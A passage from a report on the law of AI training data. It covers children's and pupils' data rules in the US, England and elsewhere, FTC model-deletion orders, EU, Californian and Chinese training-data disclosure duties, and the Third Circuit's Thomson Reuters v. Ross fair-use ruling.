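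The commission left the role of schools unsettled. Its existing guidance lets a school consent on behalf of parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. In 2024 it proposed writing this into the rules. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the proposal would also have required contracts dividing responsibilities between schools and companies. The commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because the Education Department had said it intended to amend the FERPA regulations, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. PIPC's *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* calls this a "flimsy excuse" that leaves schools and parents uncertain. In June 2026 the FERPA regulation on reuse still had its 2011 wording.

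Schools can still consent under the old guidance, as K-12 Dive reported. A school clearly cannot agree to the sale of pupils' essays to an AI developer, because that is a commercial use. It is less clear whether a school can let a company use those essays to train the tutor its pupils use. The 2024 proposal would have allowed a company to improve the service a school had authorised, but it was withdrawn, leaving companies without a firm answer. They have some reason to be careful. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* reports that an FTC commissioner said shortly before the April deadline that the agency was "willing and eager" to enforce the new rules.

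### Edmodo and the deletion of models

The FTC had already sued Edmodo, a company that ran virtual classrooms where teachers could share materials and hold discussions. According to THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023), the government accused Edmodo of collecting data from at least 36 million American children without their parents' consent and using it for advertising.

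Edmodo told schools in its terms of service that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA. Teachers who signed up for the free version saw a link to those terms but did not have to open it. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *FTC Says Ed Tech Provider Edmodo Unlawfully Used Children's Personal Information* (2023), the schools' agreement did not count because Edmodo had not told them enough about its data collection, and because no school can authorise advertising on a parent's behalf.

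Edmodo settled in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), gave the company 60 days to destroy children's data for which it still had no valid consent. Within 90 days it also had to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from data collected without consent, and confirm this in a sworn statement. The order suspended the $6 million penalty because Edmodo could not pay.

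The order does not establish that Edmodo had trained any such model, and the company had closed its American service in 2022, so the deletion clause may have had little effect on it. The clause was more important as a warning, because deletion takes away the benefit of unlawful data, while a company that is only fined can keep what it has built. The FTC had already used this remedy to protect children in 2022, when it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Shortly after the Edmodo settlement, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed not to improve its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete.

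Deletion is much harsher for a large language model than for an app's recommendation software. An essay of 750 tokens would be one part in 20 billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but a model trained on that corpus would still have been developed "in part" from the essay. Destroying the model over one essay would be disproportionate, and the FTC would probably not ask for it. The case for deletion would be strong if a company had knowingly trained on millions of children's chats. These companies all agreed to their orders, so the cases do not show whether a judge would impose deletion on a developer that fought it.

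A company can limit the risk by keeping pupils' data out of its general model and using it only to fine-tune a separate one. It could then delete the separate model without losing the main product.

### England's standards for AI products

In the 2023 version of *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, England's Department for Education told schools not to let anyone train generative AI on pupils' work without appropriate consent or a copyright exception. This made schools responsible for compliance, though they seldom know what a supplier does with a prompt.

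In January 2025 the Department for Education published standards aimed mainly at suppliers, and it updated them a year later. Its *Generative AI* (2026) covers topics from filtering harmful content to discouraging pupils from treating a chatbot as a friend. Two of its sections deal with training AI models.

Under the privacy section, suppliers should assess the risks to personal data and regularly give pupils a privacy notice in language suited to their age. They should not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training and fine-tuning, unless they have confirmed a lawful basis. The department notes that Britain's privacy regulator considers legitimate interests the likely basis for generative AI products that children use, so a supplier may be able to satisfy this section without asking anyone for consent.

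The intellectual property section is stricter. A supplier must not collect, store or use work by pupils or teachers for any commercial purpose unless the copyright owner agrees. If the owner is under 18, a parent or guardian must agree instead. The department lists training, fine-tuning, product improvement and product development as commercial purposes, so English suppliers do not get the leeway American guidance gives for improving a service. A teacher usually cannot give this permission, because her employer probably owns the copyright in material she creates for work.

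These sections protect a pupil's writing more than facts about her. A supplier needs her parent's permission to train on her essay because the essay is a creative work. To train on her reading age or test scores, which are not creative works, the supplier needs only a lawful basis under data-protection law, though most parents would probably be more concerned about the test scores.

The copyright section also gives older pupils no say, so a father could agree to training that his 17-year-old daughter objects to. Asking for both signatures would fix this with little extra work, since a supplier that has to contact the parents can also ask the pupil.

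The standards are guidance, although they use the word "must". Ignoring them is not in itself illegal, but a supplier that does so may infringe copyright or break data-protection law. A school can also write the standards into its contract with a supplier. Suppliers may still be unsure what the standards require in practice. The department is working with the University of Oxford on an online collection of examples, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to contribute imagined products and classroom scenarios.

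### UNESCO, Australia and American contracts

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published guidance on generative AI in education in September 2023. It recommended a minimum age of 13 for pupils who talk to chatbots on their own. It also urged governments to make developers obtain informed, explicit consent before collecting personal information for their models. Such a rule would be stricter than the GDPR, but UNESCO cannot bind governments or companies.

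Australia's education ministers agreed a national framework for schools later that year. They asked schools to avoid collecting pupils' data unnecessarily, limit how long anyone keeps it, prevent its further distribution and prohibit its sale. Schools should also tell families what data an AI tool collects. The framework guides schools and does not specify who must agree before a supplier trains on an essay. An Australian school that wants a ban has to put one in its contract. (In the EU, the AI Act adds duties for systems that mark pupils' work or decide their admission.)

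American school districts often start from a template contract, the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, which the lawyer Mark Williams wrote with members of the Student Data Privacy Consortium. Eduverse's *NDPA v2.2 Standard* reports that a search of the current text, version 2.2, found no mention of artificial intelligence or model training, so districts that want a clause on training have to add their own. The omission does not give companies permission to train, because FERPA's limits on reuse still apply. But it leaves room for argument about training on de-identified work, which the first version of the agreement let companies use to develop their educational products.

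A stricter contract appeared in September 2026. The National Academy for AI Instruction, a New York training centre for teachers created in 2025 with the American Federation of Teachers, negotiated it with Microsoft. The first principle of the academy's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026) bars companies from training on pupils' or educators' data, with one narrow exception for safety. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, the ban also covers using the data to improve a model, and every American school district can add the terms to an existing agreement without renegotiating it. Education Week called Microsoft the first large AI developer to accept legally binding standards of this kind.

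| Rule | Binding? | Position on training |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Yes, on schools that receive federal education money | No reuse of identifiable records beyond the purpose for which the school shared them |
| COPPA rules | Yes, on companies that collect data from children under 13 | Separate parental consent to disclose data for AI training |
| SOPIPA and similar state laws | Yes, on companies that serve schools in those states | No commercial use of pupils' data, with exceptions |
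| English product standards | No, but the laws behind them are | A parent's permission to train on a minor's work |
| UNESCO guidance | No | Explicit consent for personal information |
| Australian framework | No | No specific rule on who must consent |
| Standard US district agreement, version 2.2 | Yes, on companies that sign it | No clause on AI |
| Microsoft's 2026 terms | Yes, in districts that add them | No training, except for safety |

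A district can enforce the contract terms itself, whereas it has to wait for a federal agency to enforce the statutes. But the district has to know that the terms exist and ask for them, and parents are not parties to the contract.

### Evidence that companies comply

Products sold for education, such as ChatGPT Edu, generally exclude pupils' data from training. But teachers often used AI apps their district had not approved, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025). The head of a school-software company told Axios that most schools had blocked chatbots in the 2024–25 school year but were about to allow them.

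A teacher who signs up for an unapproved app may agree to consumer terms without noticing. She may also lack the authority to accept them for the district, since many districts let only a few administrators sign contracts. The company could then hold pupils' work without a valid agreement with the school. If a pupil uses a personal account at home without the school's involvement, FERPA probably does not apply, and whether the company trains on her work depends on the chatbot's ordinary settings.

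Audits of education apps give reasons to doubt privacy promises. In 2022 Human Rights Watch examined more than 160 products that governments had recommended for remote learning during the pandemic. It concluded that 89% handled data in ways that endangered or violated children's rights, mostly by tracking children or sending their data to advertising companies. Researchers could watch the apps transmit data, but the tests predate ChatGPT and do not show how often companies train on schoolwork.

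Training is much harder to check because it happens on the company's own servers. Tests that outsiders can run would rarely show whether a model was trained on a particular essay, so someone would have to inspect the company's records. Many school apps also run on another developer's model, so the inspection would have to cover both companies. The Department for Education makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring what happens further up the supply chain, so the school at least has one company to question.

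### A 13-year-old's essay

Suppose a 13-year-old pastes her essay about her grandmother's move from Jamaica into her school's chatbot for feedback, and the company that runs the chatbot wants to train its commercial model on the essay. Whose permission the company needs depends on where she goes to school and what the company does to the essay before training.

| What the company does | England, if it follows the standards | United States |
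|---|---|---|
| Gives feedback only | The school | The school, under FERPA's school-official exception |
| Trains on the essay with identifying details | A parent; the company also needs a lawful basis for the personal data | A parent, in writing |
| Trains on the essay after de-identifying it | A parent | Possibly nobody |

In England the school can authorise feedback on the essay but not training on it, because the pupil owns the copyright. At 13, she needs a parent to give permission for her. The company would still need that permission if it removed her name, because the copyright remains. She may be able to agree to the privacy terms herself, since British data-protection law lets a 13-year-old consent to an online service's use of her data. The grandmother has no copyright claim, but she could object to the use of her personal data if the essay still identifies her.

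If an English supplier ignored the standards and trained its model abroad, the family would face the same obstacle as Getty and might have to rely on data-protection law or ask the school to enforce its contract.

In the United States, COPPA no longer protects the pupil, because she has turned 13. If a 12-year-old classmate pasted in a similar essay, the company would need parental consent to train on it, and separate consent to pass it to another developer for training. Many classes include both 12- and 13-year-olds, so a careful company would treat every pupil in them as under 13.

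FERPA still protects the 13-year-old as long as the essay identifies her. The school-official exception covers the feedback but not the training of a general model, so a parent has to consent to the training in writing. If the company properly de-identifies the essay, FERPA no longer applies. Copyright still applies, but the company could argue fair use, relying on the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta. State law or the school's contract might still forbid the training. If neither did and the fair use argument succeeded, the company could train on the essay without the agreement of the pupil, her parents or the school.

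### The case for training on pupils' work

The best reason to allow some training on pupils' work is that pupils write differently from the adults who wrote most of the web. A model trained on little work by 11-year-olds may treat an ordinary error as a serious problem, or miss a good idea in a badly spelled sentence. The risk is greater for pupils who are still learning English, have a disability or write in a dialect that filters tend to remove from web data, and these pupils could gain the most from an AI tutor that could interpret their writing accurately.

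Researchers have already built collections of schoolwork. The PERSUADE corpus contains more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, and developers have used it to train software that identifies the parts of an argument. In August 2024 the British government announced a £4 million project to pool lesson plans, curriculum documents and anonymised pupil assessments for AI companies. It reported that a model given this kind of material was 92% accurate, compared with 67% for one without it. This result supports giving models better educational material, but it does not show how much of the gain depended on pupils' own work, or that a company needs every essay typed into its chatbot.

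A fair scheme would collect a limited set of essays for a stated educational purpose. Parents and pupils would both have to opt in, and refusing could not affect a pupil's marks or access to the chatbot. The company would remove identifying details and have a person check the result, because software that removes names can miss a family story that identifies the pupil. It would use the essays to train a smaller model instead of its general one, so that it could retrain the smaller model if a family withdrew. Schools could reasonably ask for a lower price in return for supplying the essays.

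The main objection is that consent at school is rarely given freely. The form comes from a teacher who marks the child's work, and some parents will sign to avoid seeming difficult. Others may sign without understanding that developers cannot easily remove an essay's influence from a trained model. Pupils might also write less honestly if they thought a company would keep their work, which would be a loss in subjects where teachers ask them to write about their own lives.

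Opt-in consent may also skew the training data, because the families who respond may be better off or more confident in English than those who do not. If so, the tool would improve least for the pupils it was meant to help. Developers could reduce this problem by recruiting families from under-represented groups and paying them for essays written as training data. That would cost more than taking text from a school's chatbot, but the pupils would know why they were writing and could decline without missing any schoolwork.

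## 2025 and 2026: laws requiring developers to disclose their training data

Parents can object to training on a child's essay, and a novelist can refuse a use of her book, charge for it or sue over it, only if they know about it. Getty and the Hungarian publisher lacked evidence about training. The writers who sued Anthropic did better, largely because the lawsuit forced the company to hand over records of its downloads. But lawsuits are an expensive way to find out, and an author needs some evidence to start one.

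The EU and California now require developers to publish a description of their training data. China requires them to explain the data to regulators on request.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed two training-data duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Both duties apply even if the company gives the model away under an open licence.

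The first duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect owners' reservations under the mining exception. The Act's preamble extends this duty to companies that train their models outside the EU. Lawyers can dispute how far that extension reaches, because a preamble is not binding.

The second duty is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the aim is to help copyright owners and others exercise their rights while protecting trade secrets. The amount of detail required therefore depends on the source of the data.

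| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller ones |
| Works licensed from their owners | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video | The owners, the works and the price |
| Other private datasets | The names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
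| The developer's own crawling | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| Users' data | Whether it trained on any, and which products it came from | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | The amount |

Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest of which is over 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their data or list individual works. The summary covers only training, so developers can leave out pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question.

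A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. A dataset can contain many books and still fall below that threshold. Books3 contains 101 GiB of text, or roughly 27 billion tokens at four bytes per token. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, Books3 would be about 0.3% of it, so the developer could train on all 196,640 books without naming the dataset. Five million LibGen books averaging 100,000 tokens each would be 5% of the same total, so the developer would probably have to name LibGen.

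Another gap is that a developer that names Common Crawl does not have to list any of the websites in it, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. The Cork newspaper might appear among the top 10% of domains if OpenAI's own crawler copied its site, but OpenAI would not have to mention the paper if it got the same pages from Common Crawl. If an owner asks about a domain that is not on the list, the Commission recommends that the developer say whether it scraped that domain, but this is voluntary.

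### The Code of Practice

The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it current and make someone responsible for it
- crawl only content they can lawfully access, without bypassing paywalls, and skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers
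- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable reservations
- take steps to prevent their models from producing infringing copies
- give copyright owners a contact and a way to complain

The crawling promises apply to pages that a company collects itself or has others collect for it, so they do little about datasets that somebody else has already assembled.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must find another way to show they comply.

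### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these rules. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released major models without a meaningful summary of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one.

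On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaints tool. Companies have until August 2027 to publish training-data summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

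The threat of fines seems to have at least increased the number of summaries. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began and three months after the company published the model's safety documentation. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80 summaries. The researchers could not find summaries for another 46 models they thought needed one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5.

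The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template properly, but the Commission says it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. A novelist who doubts a summary may still have to sue to find out whether a developer used her book.

### What a newspaper could learn from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU. The editor of the Cork newspaper could learn from it that the training data contained more than 10 trillion tokens of text and included Common Crawl and pages collected by GPTBot, and that OpenAI says it obeys refusals addressed to GPTBot. That is more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, but she could not learn from it whether her articles were in the training data.

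The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives only categories, such as legal and government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". OpenAI does not say which Common Crawl snapshots it used, so a site owner cannot look up her site in them. OpenAI says it also applies sites' refusals of GPTBot to public web datasets "where those signals are available", but she cannot tell whether this protects articles that Common Crawl copied before she refused.

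OpenAI says it collected its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. Either somebody else collected the oldest pages or the dates refer to something other than crawling. An editor can't tell whether her refusal came in time without knowing which is true.

Other answers are similarly hard to use:

- **Licensed works.** The template offers only yes or no. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives that are not public.
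- **Pirated books.** OpenAI says it used a US government list of piracy sites as a "signal" when filtering. That list has long included LibGen, but a novelist cannot tell whether OpenAI removed everything that came from it.
- **Conversations.** OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained on interactions with the model, then "Yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT. Presumably the first answer means that nobody had yet used GPT-6 Astra, but a ChatGPT user who stopped reading there would get the wrong idea.

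Anthropic's *Model training notice*, a separate statement on its website, is also brief. It lists "physical texts" among the third-party material that Anthropic may use. The court record shows that the company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which readers would not guess from those two words.

### Better summaries, and what the grades measure

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a way to grade summaries using 242 questions. One researcher scores each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another checks the scores. Important answers count for more. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, meaning how clear and complete the information is, and another for usefulness, meaning how easily people can find, understand and act on it.

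The Swiss team behind Apertus earned an A and an A+ by following the template closely and filling in every field. OpenAI received a C+ and a D+ for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the Dublin lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Summaries were also hard to find, sometimes several links away from the model. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that no official registry exists.

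The researchers chose the questions and weights and did not test them with authors or publishers. The grades also measure how well a company completed the template rather than how much an owner can learn from it. Bria, an image-generation company that says it trains only on licensed data, received a B+ and an A. But the template requires little detail about licensed data, so a photographer could not tell from a completed one whether an agency had supplied her pictures.

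### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Twelve questions covered how the company acquired its data, including its five largest sources of licensed material. Another five covered the data's properties, including its size, its languages and whether outsiders could inspect it.

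Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each answer and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, because the researchers kept only nine of the old questions unchanged. Averages were lower on the questions about data, at 31% for data acquisition and 15% for data properties. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data.

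The table shows these scores beside the Dublin lab's grades. The index covers models from the first half of 2025, before the EU duty began, so the columns refer to different models.

| Company | Data acquisition, 2025 index | Data properties, 2025 index | A later EU summary | Transparency / usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | None found | – |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | None found | – |
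| Google | 33% | 0% | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ / C |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | Muse Spark | C / D+ |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | Claude Haiku 5.5 | C+ / D+ |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ / D+ |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | GPT-6 Astra | C+ / D+ |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | Mistral Large 3 | C / C |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | Grok 4.5 | C / C |

Mistral and xAI had earned no points for data disclosure but later published mediocre summaries, so the EU rule probably made the most secretive companies disclose something. IBM and Writer did well in a voluntary survey, but researchers could not find the documents the law required from them.

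### Data rules for high-risk systems in education

Article 10 of the AI Act sets separate data rules for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In education, these include software that decides admissions, marks pupils' work or monitors exams for cheating. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a pupil uses it for homework.

The provider of a high-risk system must record where its training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. It must also check for harmful biases and use data that represents the people the system will be used on. If a company trains an essay-marking system on pupils' work, these rules do not require the pupils' consent, and the records go to regulators instead of the public. The records could still reveal that schools had shared the work for another purpose.

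Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Chinese news service Yicai (2026).

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that Californians can use, if the developer released or substantially changed it since the start of 2022. Developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted works or personal information.

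The state provides no template, and the statute sets no penalty of its own, though the attorney general could sue under California's unfair-competition law. Developers of almost any large chatbot will have to answer that their training data includes copyrighted material, but a novelist can't learn from that answer whether her own book was used. She could learn more if a developer named each source individually.

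xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called the statute a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were valuable because they were not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague to follow.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, California replied that the law requires only factual statements that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American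 courts usually give governments more freedom to require factual statements than other kinds of speech. The state's argument is stronger for some of the required disclosures than for others. A hospital might well choose a chatbot based on whether its training data included personal information, but few customers would care when the developer first used a dataset.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's guide to the case, objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it took from other people. But a company can have a trade secret in its selection of material even if it owns none of the items, so this objection does not defeat the claim. A stronger objection is that xAI has since published an EU summary for Grok 4.5 and can hardly claim that the facts in it are secret. However, AB 2013 also covers some facts that the EU template does not.

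### China's rules

China regulated training data before either of them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must use data from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property rights. They need consent to train on personal data unless another law provides an exception. The main exception for web data comes from China's privacy law, which allows reasonable use of information already public unless the person has expressly refused.

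If regulators inspect a service, the company has to explain the source, size and type of its training data to them, but the measures do not require it to tell the public.

A national standards committee issued more detailed requirements in early 2024. Under these, developers should keep a licence for each open dataset, a contract for each purchased one and records of what they crawl. They should not collect pages that a site blocks through robots.txt, and should reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, which in China includes a wide range of political material. The committee recommended, but did not require, that developers publish a summary of the protected works they use and answer outsiders' questions about them.

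National standards based on this work took effect on 1 November 2025. They are formally voluntary, but they matter in practice because companies must pass a security assessment before launching many public chatbots. In principle, a Chinese regulator can therefore learn more about a corpus than a European publisher can from a summary, though authors in China still have no general right to see the records.

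### The developers' objections

Developers most often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the objection has some merit. They spend a lot of money finding good data, and a rival could learn from the exact mixture and filters. But the EU template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mixture or the filters, and competitors already know about Common Crawl. IBM has continued to sell its models after answering every question about data in the transparency index.

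Disclosure could also help attackers. If they knew which sites a developer crawls, they could buy an expired domain from the list and fill it with text designed to corrupt the next model. Developers therefore have reason to check whether a site has changed hands before crawling it again. But the risk is a weak reason to keep the names of well-known sites secret, because attackers can guess those anyway.

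In its request to suspend California's law, xAI pointed to the time and money that developers spend on finding data. Describing the data afterwards also takes work, especially for a company that kept poor records. The EU therefore lets developers leave gaps in summaries for older models if retrieving the information would be disproportionately difficult, as long as they explain why. The objection is less persuasive for new models, because a developer that logs its sources as it collects them already has most of the information it needs. Some of the best EU summaries came from small companies and public projects.

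The fourth reason for secrecy, which companies rarely mention publicly, is that disclosure helps people sue them. Wan and colleagues say that copyright lawsuits give developers an incentive to hide their data. Anthropic's settlement showed that the risk is serious in the United States. But the EU summary is meant partly to help owners enforce their rights, so the risk of lawsuits is not a reason to oppose it. The risk instead supports making disclosure compulsory, because under a voluntary system the honest companies get sued first.

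### Whether developers could list every work

A complete list of the books used in training is feasible. The lawyers in the Anthropic case compiled one of nearly half a million works, even though they had to reconstruct it from pirated files and match those files to copyright registrations. A developer that buys or licenses books could record each one's title and ISBN when it arrives.

A developer could list the addresses of the web pages it trained on, but not the works on those pages. The Olmo team had 9.7 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. At 100 bytes per address, the list would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. But the address of the Cork newspaper's page does not show that the page contains work by dozens of people, and nobody could identify who wrote billions of such pages. A public list of addresses would also help strangers find the passports,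 résumés and medical details that crawlers pick up by accident.

A search service would be more useful than a list. An owner could enter a domain, an ISBN or a distinctive sentence and find out whether the corpus contained it. Searching by sentence matters because another site may have republished the work. The Allen Institute already lets people match text against trillions of tokens of its training data, so this kind of search is feasible even for a very large corpus. A commercial developer could limit the number of searches and return only a yes or no, which would protect most of its secrets and make it harder to look up other people's personal details.

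The main weakness is that the developer would control the answers. An owner who got a "no" would need some assurance that the service had searched the whole corpus, including data the developer had since deleted. An independent auditor could provide this by comparing the search index with the developer's training logs, but only if the developer had kept them.

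## Autumn 2026: the first US appeal ruling and the dispute over a licensing market

Disclosure laws can help an author learn that a developer trained on her book, but a court must decide whether the developer needed her permission. Until autumn 2026, only trial judges had ruled on this question in the United States. On September 29, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on questions drawn from Westlaw's headnotes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten outside briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner. Disney and four other film studios filed one of the twelve, presumably because they expected the ruling to affect more than legal research.

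### Why Ross lost again

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The three judges had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair use.

Ross argued that copyright doesn't protect headnotes because they are too close to the court opinions they summarise, which nobody owns. Westlaw's instructions give this argument some support, since they tell editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote under 800 characters where possible. But the editors still had to choose which legal point to cover and which facts to include. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Montgomery-Reeves's conclusion that these choices show the minimal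 "creative spark" that copyright requires.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea, because owning the words would amount to owning the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is a good candidate for merger. However, the ruling covers only 2,243 headnotes, which the trial judge selected because Ross's training memos closely matched them and differed from the judicial opinions. Those opinions therefore provide at least one other way to make the point in each headnote.

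The design of the memos mattered for fair use. Each contained a legal question, often adapted from a headnote, and four to six passages from court opinions graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to that headnote. Ross's tool therefore learned from both the editors' wording and their judgment about which passage answered which question.

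The judges accepted that training was an intermediate step, but they looked at the product it was for. Ross charged about as much as Westlaw, compared the two in its advertisements and won over some law firms. Montgomery-Reeves called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best". After the oral argument in June, the law firm Sterne Kessler had already detected scepticism on this point, in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

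The judges also considered the market for training data. The trial judge had called data to train legal AI an "obvious" potential market, as quoted in Barry Sookman's *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (2025). In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) reports that the appeals court agreed that such a market counts, and quotes its finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to outsiders. The company had used them to train its own AI search tool, WestSearch Plus.

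### How far the ruling reaches

Mills's headline goes well beyond the ruling, which did not hold that a licensing market always defeats fair use. The judges treated the market as one consideration in a case about a direct competitor, and Ross would probably have lost even without that consideration. In the same article, Mills wrongly reports that the Third Circuit affirmed the *Bartz* ruling against Anthropic, which came from a court in another circuit. TechSpot's headline, that training on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use, is also too broad.

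Ross's tool could only return passages from existing opinions, and the judges stressed that it was not generative AI. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two further differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied. The first difference helps novelists, because the second fair use factor gives creative work more protection.

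Lawyers expected other parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rights holders' view. Some worry is justified, because the judges considered the purpose of the finished product as well as the training, and other judges could do the same with a chatbot. A chatbot that answers legal questions has much the same purpose as Westlaw, and one that summarises the news overlaps with a newspaper. Novelists would gain less from this reasoning, because most people who ask a chatbot to do something like edit an email are not looking for a substitute for a novel.

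The decision binds only trial courts in the Third Circuit, and the main chatbot cases are in New York and California. Ross asked for more time to seek a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It argued in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360 reported in *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court denied the petition on December 2. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, Ross's lawyers now plan to go to the Supreme Court, which declines most of the cases it is asked to hear. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

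### The cases against OpenAI in New York

In April 2025, a judicial panel brought together the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft from around the country before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times*, other news publishers, and groups of authors. They make several kinds of claim:

- **Training.** OpenAI copied their articles and books to train its models.
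- **Pirated books.** The authors say that OpenAI downloaded books from LibGen. OpenAI deleted two of its early book collections in 2022, before anyone sued.
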